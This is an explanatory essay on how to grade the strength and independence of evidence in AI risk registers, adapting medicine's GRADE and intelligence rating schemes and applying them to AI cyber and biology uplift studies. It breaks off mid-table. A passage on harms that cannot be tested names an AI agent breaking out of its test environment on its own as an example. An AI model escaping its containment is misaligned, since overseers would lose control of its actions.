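# Grading the strength and independence of evidence for AI risks

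## What a risk entry claims and what counts as evidence for it

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence keep lists of what could go wrong with it, usually called risk registers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Risk Register* defines one as a central record of the current risks within a given scope or organisation. Each line, or risk entry, states a harm, how it could come about, how probable and how severe it would be, and the measures in place against it. The evidence for an entry includes material such as test results, trials, incident reports and specialists' opinions. Grading that evidence means judging its strength and its independence. Strength is how far a piece of evidence should move a careful reader towards or away from a claim. Independence is whether several pieces of evidence check the claim separately or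 repeat a single error.

### The parts of an entry

AI developers borrowed the risk register from older fields such as cybersecurity. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), gives a template with twelve fields. Several are administrative, such as the identifier, owner and status. The central field is the description, which has to be a scenario with a source of threat, a weakness, something of value and a result. The guide's example of a useless entry is "I'm worried about floods". An assessor can assess a scenario in which a hurricane's storm surge floods the data centre, damages the file servers and costs the firm revenue.

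The harm is the outcome of the scenario, and the pathway is the chain of steps leading to it. For AI risks, the chain usually involves people's actions as well as the model's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches a pathway for ransomware, in which moderately resourced criminals use AI to harvest the email addresses of small firms, generate malicious software and write convincing phishing messages. Each step then takes less expertise and time, attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and small firms lose more money. Each link in this chain is a separate claim. A test in which a model writes working malware supports one link, but it doesn't establish whether criminals would use the malware or whether the victims' defences would hold.

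Likelihood in a register is how probable the harm is, and it means little without a time period. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Quinn and colleagues multiply the two, so a 10% annual chance of losing $2 million is an exposure of $200,000. Few AI risks have the loss records to support such a figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over point probabilities for novel or rare events.

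The last part of a risk entry is the mitigations, the measures that reduce likelihood or severity. Readers need to know whether the stated likelihood already accounts for them, because a model that refuses most harmful requests poses a different risk from the same model without its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues add that many AI safeguards are too recent to have any track record, so the entry's claims about their effect are also uncertain.

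None of the twelve fields in the NIST template is for recording the evidence behind the likelihood or the quality of that evidence. Quinn and colleagues put assumptions and reasoning in a separate document, the risk detail record. This works if somebody fills in the record and readers can see it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for giving minimal detail on how the developer determines the probability and severity of its risks.

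### Where the evidence comes from

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task, tools and a number of attempts, then score what it achieves. A recent one comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models autonomously compromised a simulated company network that the institute had hardened and left without a planted route of attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

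A success of this kind shows that the ability exists, at least in that network. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because it may reflect either the model or the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers often allow a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have. They also caution that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot by themselves express a risk.

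Benchmarks are similar to these evaluations but standardised. Researchers run a model on a fixed set of problems and report the share it solves. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) names Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym as examples for security work. Scores are easy to produce and to compare between models, but they measure performance several causal steps away from any harm. If the problems were in a model's training data, part of its score may also come from memorisation.

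Trials with human participants come closer to showing what difference a model makes to a person, which is the question most misuse entries raise. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, and the difference between the groups' results is the "uplift". *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at the research organisation RAND and commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Uplift in completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants, but nearly everyone failed the harder attacks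 with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

The result was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running 2026 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge. This was a capability evaluation, not a second trial, because no novices took part and the challenges had no active defenders. Still, citing the first study in a risk entry on a 2026 agent without its date and setup would be a mistake.

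In biology too, the result can depend on which task is tested. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to large language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks working in a laboratory. According to the survey of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), this trial found no significant uplift on its main outcome and a modest benefit on intermediate steps. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot convey. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and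 found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. If that is a large part of the reason, better models could change the result.

Incident reports by victims, investigators or journalists describe actual events rather than simulated ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that an unskilled attacker breached 14 companies while AI agents did the legwork. A single case like this is good evidence that such attacks are possible but poor evidence of how common they are. Collections of incidents only partly solve this problem because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, many rely on voluntary reports and may favour the most publicised events.

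Broader field evidence can point the other way. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) covers a study by three British universities, which drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums. The researchers found that coding assistants mostly helped people who already had skills. This is compatible with the earlier finding about an exceptional attacker, because the study looked at a whole population from late 2022 onwards, through what its members chose to post.

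Expert judgement fills the gaps that tests and records leave. The organisers of a panel put the same questions to several specialists, let them compare reasons, and often ask again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of a list of risks would be over five years. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert was given benchmark scores and estimated the factors of an attack scenario for each score. A single ransomware model required 50 such estimates per expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such estimates as an intermediate step from capability levels to the numbers in a risk model. The experts may well add knowledge of attackers and defenders that no benchmark contains, but their estimates are not new observations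 of the AI model.

### Likelihood, confidence and the likelihood ratio

Suppose an insurer follows 1,000 small firms for a year and 100 of them suffer a ransomware attack. It puts the yearly likelihood of an attack on a similar firm at 10%. A consultant who has no records for a new type of attack also guesses 10% when pressed. The two entries look the same in a risk register, but they differ in confidence, which is how well founded a judgement is.

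New evidence affects the two estimates differently. Suppose both kinds of attack are then tracked across ten more firms for a year, and each kind hits five of the ten. The insurer now has 105 attacks in 1,010 firms, so its estimate rises to 10.4%. If the consultant's guess was worth about as much as having seen one attack among ten firms, the new total is six in twenty, and the estimate rises to 30%. A low likelihood can therefore come with high confidence or almost none, and more evidence is worth gathering in the second case. The cyber panel in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recorded likelihood and confidence separately. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those bounds.

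Strength of evidence has a measure of its own, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Take the claim that a model could materially help untrained attackers, and a test that finds no such help. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the test would come out this way 90% of the time if the claim were false, and 30% of the time if it were true, because testers sometimes fail to bring out an ability that is there. Then

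likelihood ratio = 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3

To update the odds on the claim, the reader multiplies them by the ratio. A reader who started at even odds, 1 to 1, ends at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A ratio above 1 would have raised the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 would have left them unchanged. A test has a ratio of 1 when it is so weak that its result is "no help" equally often whether or not the model can help.

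The likelihood in a risk register is easy to confuse with a likelihood ratio. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management treats "likelihood" as a synonym for probability, while statisticians use it in a narrower sense. The likelihood in a register is the probability of the harm. The likelihood ratio compares two probabilities of the evidence, so a ratio of 1/3 does not mean that the harm has a one-in-three chance of happening.

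### An invented entry with seven pieces of evidence

The following entry and all its evidence are invented. It concerns a general-purpose model, and its central claim is that the model could materially help untrained users carry out a damaging cyberattack. The harm is the damage to the organisation attacked. In the pathway, a user who lacks the skill to break into a network gets that skill from the model and then breaks in. The mitigations are the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring of accounts. The assessors have not yet filled in the likelihood, because it depends heavily on whether the central claim is true. They have seven items of evidence.

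| Item (invented) | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's own test | No material help |
| B | An outside evaluator's test, with the developer's prompts and tools | No material help |
| C | A government institute's test, on the same setup | No material help |
| D | A benchmark of security problems from public repositories | High score |
| E | A second benchmark, with problems from the same repositories | High score |
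| F | A small controlled trial with novices | Slightly better results with AI, within the range of chance |
| G | The judgement of an expert panel | An estimate made after reading A to F |

A, B and C count against the claim, D and E give it some support, and F supports it weakly. A, B and C come from three different organisations, which looked for material help and found none. With the ratio of 1/3 from above for each of these tests, even odds on the claim fall to 1 to 27, a probability of under 4%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent given whether the claim is true. If B and C could only have repeated A's errors, the probability is 25%, the same as with A alone. D and E may not be independent of each other, because their problems came from a common source, and G may not be independent of the rest, because its members had read everything else. The seven items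 may therefore amount to fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence.

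## Rating a body of evidence the way medicine does

Doctors have long had to judge how far to trust a group of studies that address one question but vary in quality. The invented cyber entry poses the same problem. Medicine's most widely used method for this is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An informal group began work on it in 2000, and according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations endorse or use it. In 2025 the BMJ, a medical journal, published Core GRADE, a seven-part series that reduces a large body of guidance to its essentials.

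### From a question to a grade

Reviewers fix the question before they look at any study. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) divides the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For the invented entry, the population might be untrained users, the intervention access to the model, the comparison access to the internet alone, and the outcome a completed attack on a test network. Because the outcome is fixed in advance, reviewers can't pick whichever one produced the most striking result.

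They then collect the studies that address the question and, where they can, combine the results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Each grade applies to the whole body of evidence on one outcome. Ten trials of a drug may deserve a high grade for deaths and a lower one for quality of life, because investigators can trace nearly every death but lose touch with many patients who should fill in questionnaires. The four grades are high, moderate, low and very low.

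GRADE rates certainty, which corresponds to confidence in a risk entry. The GRADE Working Group defines it as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, so reviewers also have to choose the threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two options, no effect and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. In its example, corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers who ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths have no reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision, since the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. Reviewers who count only 10 or more prevented deaths as important do mark it down, since the true figure could be 6. The same data can therefore receive two different grades,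 so a grade means little unless it is reported with the claim it rates.

The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials start at high because random allocation makes the groups alike in everything except the treatment, apart from chance differences. Observational studies compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. They start at low because the two groups may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes.

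### Reasons to rate down and up

Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the grade. The first is risk of bias, meaning flaws in a study's design or conduct that could push its result away from the truth. Typical flaws are outcome assessors knowing which patients received the treatment and outcomes missing for some patients. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reviewers class each study as low or high risk and check how much weight each class carries in the pooled result. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight, the grade usually drops. If low-risk studies carry an appreciable share and disagree with the others, reviewers use only the low-risk ones. In one review of pneumonia treatment, treated patients left hospital 1 day earlier in low-risk trials and 4.4 days earlier in high-risk trials, so the reviewers used the 1-day figure. If both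 classes agree, reviewers keep all the studies and don't lower the grade, because they take the agreement as a sign that the flaws had little effect.

Inconsistency means results differ between studies and nobody can explain why. Imprecision means the studies had too few participants or events to settle the question. Under Core GRADE, reviewers lower the rating if the confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, usually by two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

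Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies. The participants may be younger than the people of interest, the comparison treatment may be out of date, or investigators may have measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kidney patients at risk of fractures. Blood measures of calcium and phosphate are a very remote stand-in for broken bones and lower the evidence rating by two levels, while bone density is closer and may lower it by only one.

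Publication bias arises when a study's results influence whether it is published. The US Food and Drug Administration judged 38 of the 74 antidepressant trials registered with it to be positive, and 37 of these were published. The other 36 had negative or questionable results; 22 of them were never published, and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers can rarely document such gaps, so under Core GRADE they record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

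The rating of sound observational evidence can also go up. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 may raise it one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 may raise it two, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. Studies of cot death found odds 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts, enough to raise the rating one level. A dose-response pattern, in which more of the cause goes with more of the effect, is another reason to raise the rating, though Guyatt and colleagues warn that it can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and the smoking caused the cancer. A third reason, in the full GRADE scheme, is that any remaining bias would have worked against the effect the studies found.

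### How well the grades perform

A grading scheme is useful only if different people reach similar grades and if high grades go to results that last. Evidence on whether people reach similar grades is mixed. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) trained raters to use GRADE and had them separately assess the evidence for 16 outcomes. Agreement between two raters was moderate, both among members of the GRADE Working Group and among students of research methods. Several of the researchers had helped develop GRADE. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues tested it from outside that group, on two reviews covering 48 and 125 studies. Agreement between experienced reviewers was poor to moderate on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

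The results on the second point are weaker. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) used a US variant of GRADE whose lowest grade is "insufficient". Two raters graded each of 160 bodies of evidence, of which 17 were rated high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient. The researchers then checked what proportion of estimates at each grade stayed stable as later studies were added, and compared this with what producers and users of reviews had expected in an international survey. High-grade estimates changed more often than respondents expected, and estimates graded low or insufficient changed less often.

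They also calculated a concordance index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that stayed stable had a better grade than a randomly chosen one that changed. An index of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, with confidence intervals that reached down to 0.50 or below, so the grades may have predicted stability no better than chance.

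Stability is an imperfect test, since an estimate can stay the same because every later study has the same flaw. A later paper, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), gave the scheme somewhat more support. It found that high-grade evidence did change less often, but that the size of effects did not differ systematically between high-grade and low-grade evidence. The grades seem to help somewhat in predicting which results will last, though less than the people who use them assume. Their more certain benefit is that reviewers have to write down why they trust or distrust the evidence, so others can dispute a particular reason.

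### Grading the trial with laboratory novices

GRADE was made for treatments, but a trial of AI assistance has the same form as a trial of a treatment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* compared 77 novices who had language models and the internet with 76 who had only the internet. The preregistered primary outcome was completion of three core laboratory tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

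Because this is a randomised trial, it starts with a rating of high. The table shows its ratings as evidence for two claims, one about the models in the trial and one about the models of late 2026. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from the trial team. They assume that 3 percentage points is the smallest important change in the completion rate.

| Reason to rate down | Claim: mid-2025 models made little or no difference to such novices | Claim: current models make little or no difference to such novices |
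|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | None | None |
| Inconsistency | Only one trial | Only one trial |
| Indirectness | None | One or two levels |
| Imprecision | Two levels | Two levels |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| Resulting grade | Low | Very low |

The trial does well on risk of bias. An independent statistician ran the randomisation, and the people who assessed and analysed the results did not know who had used a language model. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 with language models and 12 without, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Participants knew which group they were in. If that discouraged people without AI, it would have made the AI look more helpful than it was, so it cannot explain why the trial found no benefit. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, which could have hidden a benefit,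 but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Imprecision is the trial's main weakness. Core GRADE converts a risk ratio into an absolute difference by applying it to the comparison group's rate. With a rate of 6.6%, the interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer completions to about 11 more. The evidence drops two levels because that range includes both an important decrease and an important increase. A larger threshold for what counts as important would change the rating. The researchers had planned for completion to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The trial makes a gain of that size, nearly 22 points, look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the observed 6.6% rate, which is based on five people.

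The power of the trial, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, makes the same point in terms of the likelihood ratio. The researchers estimate a power of about 36% if language models double the odds of success, so the trial would miss such an effect 64% of the time. If there were no effect, a test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would report no significant difference 95% of the time. Then

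likelihood ratio = 0.64 / 0.95 ≈ 0.67

A reader who thought a doubling of the odds and no effect equally probable would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The power to detect a tripling was 73%, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.28, and a reader who thought a tripling and no effect equally probable would lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to 22%. These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant. The completion rate was slightly lower with AI, which is some further evidence against a large effect.

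Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a model that pooled the results of all five tasks. The estimated effect on a typical task was a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. The probability of any increase was 85.5%. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more probable than the primary result suggests, but the evidence for it is no stronger, because the interval still includes no effect and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. They disclosed this, and other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

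The two columns of the table differ on indirectness. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and most of its models were already available when it began. GPT-5 became available in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Medicine has the same difficulty with devices that change quickly. Guyatt and colleagues describe panels on diabetes technology that repeatedly had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete glucose monitors and including them at a lower grade. For language models, including the trial at a lower grade makes sense because it still provides evidence about how novices use such help. Newer models may give better advice, so whether the evidence loses one level or two depends on how much the models' incorrect advice contributed to the result.

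Another mismatch is in how people used the models. Some participants hardly used them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Guyatt and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem in a trial of colonoscopy screening. An invitation to screening cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, while an analysis of Norwegian participants estimated a cut of 45% for people who went. The first figure is more useful to a health ministry deciding whether to offer screening, and the second to a patient deciding whether to go. The laboratory trial is likewise better evidence about the average novice than about a determined one with practice in prompting, and the researchers caution against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case. Heavier use did not predict success in the one task where they could check this, so it is unclear how much a determined novice would gain.

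### Harms that nobody can put to a trial

The laboratory trial was possible because its tasks were a safe substitute for the harm. Nobody can randomise cities to a pandemic or power grids to an AI-assisted attack, and a harm that has never happened leaves no observational record. Under a scheme that ranks trials first, many of the gravest risks in a register will therefore get the lowest grades, while minor harms that are easy to test can get high ones. Readers who use the grades to decide how seriously to treat each risk would put those minor harms ahead of the grave ones.

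*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a broader version of this objection. It criticizes the demand that governments hold off on regulating AI until the evidence meets a high standard, though it doesn't discuss GRADE. One of its arguments is that research concentrates on what is easy to measure. For instance, developers can readily find and train away a language model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases in its associations persist and are harder to study.

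They also argue that a good record can be misleading when a failure would be unprecedented. The Challenger space shuttle had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But nine successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If each launch had the same independent 28% chance of failing, nine successes in a row would still occur 5% of the time.

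The people Casper and colleagues criticise also have a reasonable concern, because strict rules are costly and hard to reverse, and almost any disaster can be made to sound plausible. One group of researchers asks for a high standard of evidence only where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues answer that rules requiring companies to look for and disclose risks are different, because they produce the missing evidence. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong in a given case.

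The best defence of GRADE against the objection is that both sides could accept a grade of "very low" for a catastrophic AI risk and still disagree about what to do. A low grade means that the evidence is weak, not that the risk is small. In the table above, the claim that current models make little or no difference to novices is graded "very low". That grade is closer to a warning than to an all-clear, because it means the trial gives little assurance of safety.

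GRADE also separates grading the evidence from deciding what to recommend, which has its own criteria, such as the balance of benefits and harms. For example, trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced covid-19 deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. When the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests indicated that the antibodies barely neutralised it, but no trials had tested the drugs against it. Guyatt and colleagues recount that the WHO panel judged the old trials to be only very indirect evidence and still issued strong recommendations against the drugs. In a risk register, too, how to respond to a low grade is a separate decision.

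The ranking of trials is also less rigid than the objection assumes. Some harms almost never happen without the treatment, so a study of them hardly needs a comparison group. One study followed more than 97,000 outpatients after a colonoscopy and found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues treat this as high-certainty evidence, although the study had no comparison group. Evidence of harms that only an AI system could cause, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment on its own, could in principle qualify too. But the records would have to be as complete as the hospital database in that study, and the evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

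Part of the objection is still valid. GRADE's lowest rating, "very low", covers everything from an unsupported guess to a well-understood mechanism with supporting laboratory results. In a register where most of the severe entries have this rating, readers can't use GRADE to tell which of them have better evidence.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Most evidence about AI models comes from evaluations and benchmarks, and GRADE has no starting level for either. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose criteria designed for this kind of evidence in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They consider when European regulators may reasonably require a developer to run an evaluation, and ask that the evaluation be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement.

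Realism and specificity largely overlap with indirectness, and rigour overlaps with risk of bias. Sensitivity has no exact counterpart in GRADE, but it matters a great deal for AI because we learn little about the next model from a benchmark that every model passes or every model fails. Mougan and colleagues also point out that an evaluation can be informative in only one direction. HonestCyberEval, an inexpensive test of whether a model can find software flaws, shows the model the relevant code. A model that fails even with this help probably can't find such flaws in realistic conditions, but success is only a weak sign of risk. A GRADE-style scheme for evaluations would therefore need to grade passes and failures separately.

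These criteria are not evidence grades, because they have no levels and no rules for moving between them. Mougan and colleagues leave it to case-by-case judgement how fully an evaluation must meet each criterion. The criteria also apply to a single evaluation, whereas inconsistency and publication bias are properties of a whole body of evidence. Assessors who apply GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating to AI evidence would do better to present the result as their own scheme, because the GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions under its name.

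Even so, the five reasons sort the items in the invented entry fairly well. Only F, the small trial with novices, starts with a high rating, and it then loses one or two levels for imprecision. Benchmarks D and E are indirect because they use a model's ability to solve security problems as a stand-in for what untrained people could do with its help. Tests A, B and C address the question more closely but involve no novices. G is a judgement about the other six items.

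The scheme is less reliable when A, B and C are assessed together. Suppose the assessors class the developer's own test, A, as high risk of bias because the developer has an interest in the result, and class B and C as low risk. All three found no material help. By Core GRADE's rule for mixed evidence, this agreement suggests that the developer's interest did little to distort A's result, so A can count in full. But B and C used A's prompts and tools, so all three tests could agree and still be wrong. An assessor who notices the common setup can rate the whole group down for risk of bias, but none of GRADE's domains specifically covers whether the studies share a source of error.

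## Rating sources and judgements the way intelligence analysts do

Intelligence analysts rate the source of a piece of information as well as its content, because an informant may be lying, mistaken or repeating a story that an adversary planted. Medical reviewers, by contrast, can usually assume that researchers are at least trying to report what they found. AI assessors have a milder form of the analysts' problem, since much of the evidence about a model comes from the company that sells it.

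### Separate grades for source and content

According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Whoever receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. A NATO standard of 2003 used these labels:

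| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects how well the information fits with everything else the analyst knows. F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgement, because nobody has used the source before (F) or there is nothing to compare the information with (6), so they are not the worst grades.

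Separate grades for the source and the report are useful because an informant with an excellent record may pass on a falsehood that somebody fed him, and a habitual liar may tell the truth. An analyst who receives a report marked A5 can ask how a trusted source came to believe an improbable story. If the rater had averaged the two grades, the analyst couldn't distinguish the report from a C3, a plausible rumour from a middling source.

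### What the top grade requires

*From Unreliable Sources*, which uses probability theory to critique the code, quotes the 2003 rules, under which the top grade depends on independence. Information earns a 1 if the rater can state "with certainty" that it comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject, but the rules give raters no method for reaching that certainty. If the rater can't guarantee a different source, the best available grade is 2, and only when earlier reports are numerous and good enough to establish the point anyway.

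Two different sources may also not be independent, since both may have heard the story from the same third person. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, criticised the NATO standard for failing to distinguish primary sources from people who relay what they heard. The distinction affects how much to trust even a single report. If an informant relays information with a reliability of 0.9, and got it from somebody with a reliability of 0.5, the report's reliability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

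Two reports can confirm each other in a circle. A rater may give the second report a 1 because it matches the first, then raise the first to a 1 because it matches the second. Both grades now rest on the same match, so a reader who counts the 1s will count that match twice.

*From Unreliable Sources* recommends tracing each piece of information back to its origin and checking where the paths could have crossed. It treats sources as independent if no information passed between them. Phone records linking two informants, or evidence that they were in the same place, make independence less likely, while hostility between them makes it more likely. For tests of AI models, a similar search would look for shared prompts, tools, test problems and staff.

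### How people use the code

In practice, raters don't assign the two grades independently. Kelly and colleagues cite a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in which raters mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Irwin and Mandel suggest that B2 is especially popular because it makes a source look valuable without making the rater look gullible. If raters derive the number from the letter, the two grades record only one judgement.

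People who read the codes are inconsistent too. Samet (1975) gave US Army captains pairs of codes attached to reports about two camps, and asked which camp was more likely to come under attack. He also asked them to assign a probability to each code. In a third of cases, the captain's two probabilities were equal or contradicted his choice.

Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments on how people interpret the codes, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw codes with no report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings. For most questions, the letter and the number had roughly equal effects, although only the number describes the information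 itself. The letter usually had more effect on ratings of trustworthiness.

Participants answered most of the questions twice, so the researchers could test whether people are less consistent when the letter and number conflict, as in A5. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found that they were, but their scoring rule favoured ratings near 0 or 100, which matching codes such as A1 tend to receive. Kelly and colleagues used a rule that slightly penalises extreme ratings, and the analysts scored as least consistent on the matching codes. The original effect also disappeared when they rescored the 2023 data. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether the code leads people to sound conclusions.

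The analysts and the public answered similarly, so professional experience may make little difference to how people read the codes. However, only 62% of the analysts were familiar with the scales.

Irwin and Mandel conclude that such scales hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. People can take "usually reliable" to mean quite different success rates, and a source who is reliable on one topic may be useless on another. Irwin and Mandel would replace all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines, including a list of questions for evaluators. These questions cover whether the source has access to the information and the expertise to report it, what the source thinks the evaluator wants to hear, and how the information changed on its way up the reporting chain. Answering them takes longer than assigning a code, and the answers are harder to compare across a long register. However, a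 reader who disagrees with a rating can see which answer to dispute.

### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

The Admiralty Code applies to single reports. For conclusions drawn from many reports, US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. The first version appeared in 2007, after the agencies, relying partly on a single defector known as Curveball, had wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

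The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates likelihood from confidence, as a risk entry should. Analysts express likelihood in seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "unlikely" (20–45%) and "likely" (55–80%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Their confidence may rest on the judgement's logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on their understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might remember only that the chance of something was high.

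Likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent, though. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), gives an example with two invented countries. It makes no sense to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia and then express low confidence in that judgement, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

Very low likelihoods, which are common in AI risk registers, raise the same issue. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly likelihood of a harm at 1% but considers 21% equally plausible. The assessor should enter the average, 11%. An assessor can still report a low likelihood with low confidence, but only if the figure already accounts for the higher values they can't rule out.

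The university's paper also found that most agencies had agreed on three confidence levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on how to choose between them. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. One agency could therefore report "high confidence" and another "moderate" on the same evidence. Readers couldn't tell what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate". The paper recommended more research on whether the agencies should use confidence levels at all. The 2015 directive still doesn't define the levels, so an AI risk register that borrows the three labels needs its own criteria.

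Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement either. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested the rubric that ODNI uses to check whether intelligence reports meet the directive's standards. Fifteen current or former postgraduates with experience of marking essays trained for two hours, then each graded the same 64 reports on hypothetical problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when scores mostly reflect who did the grading and 1 when raters agree perfectly.

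| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
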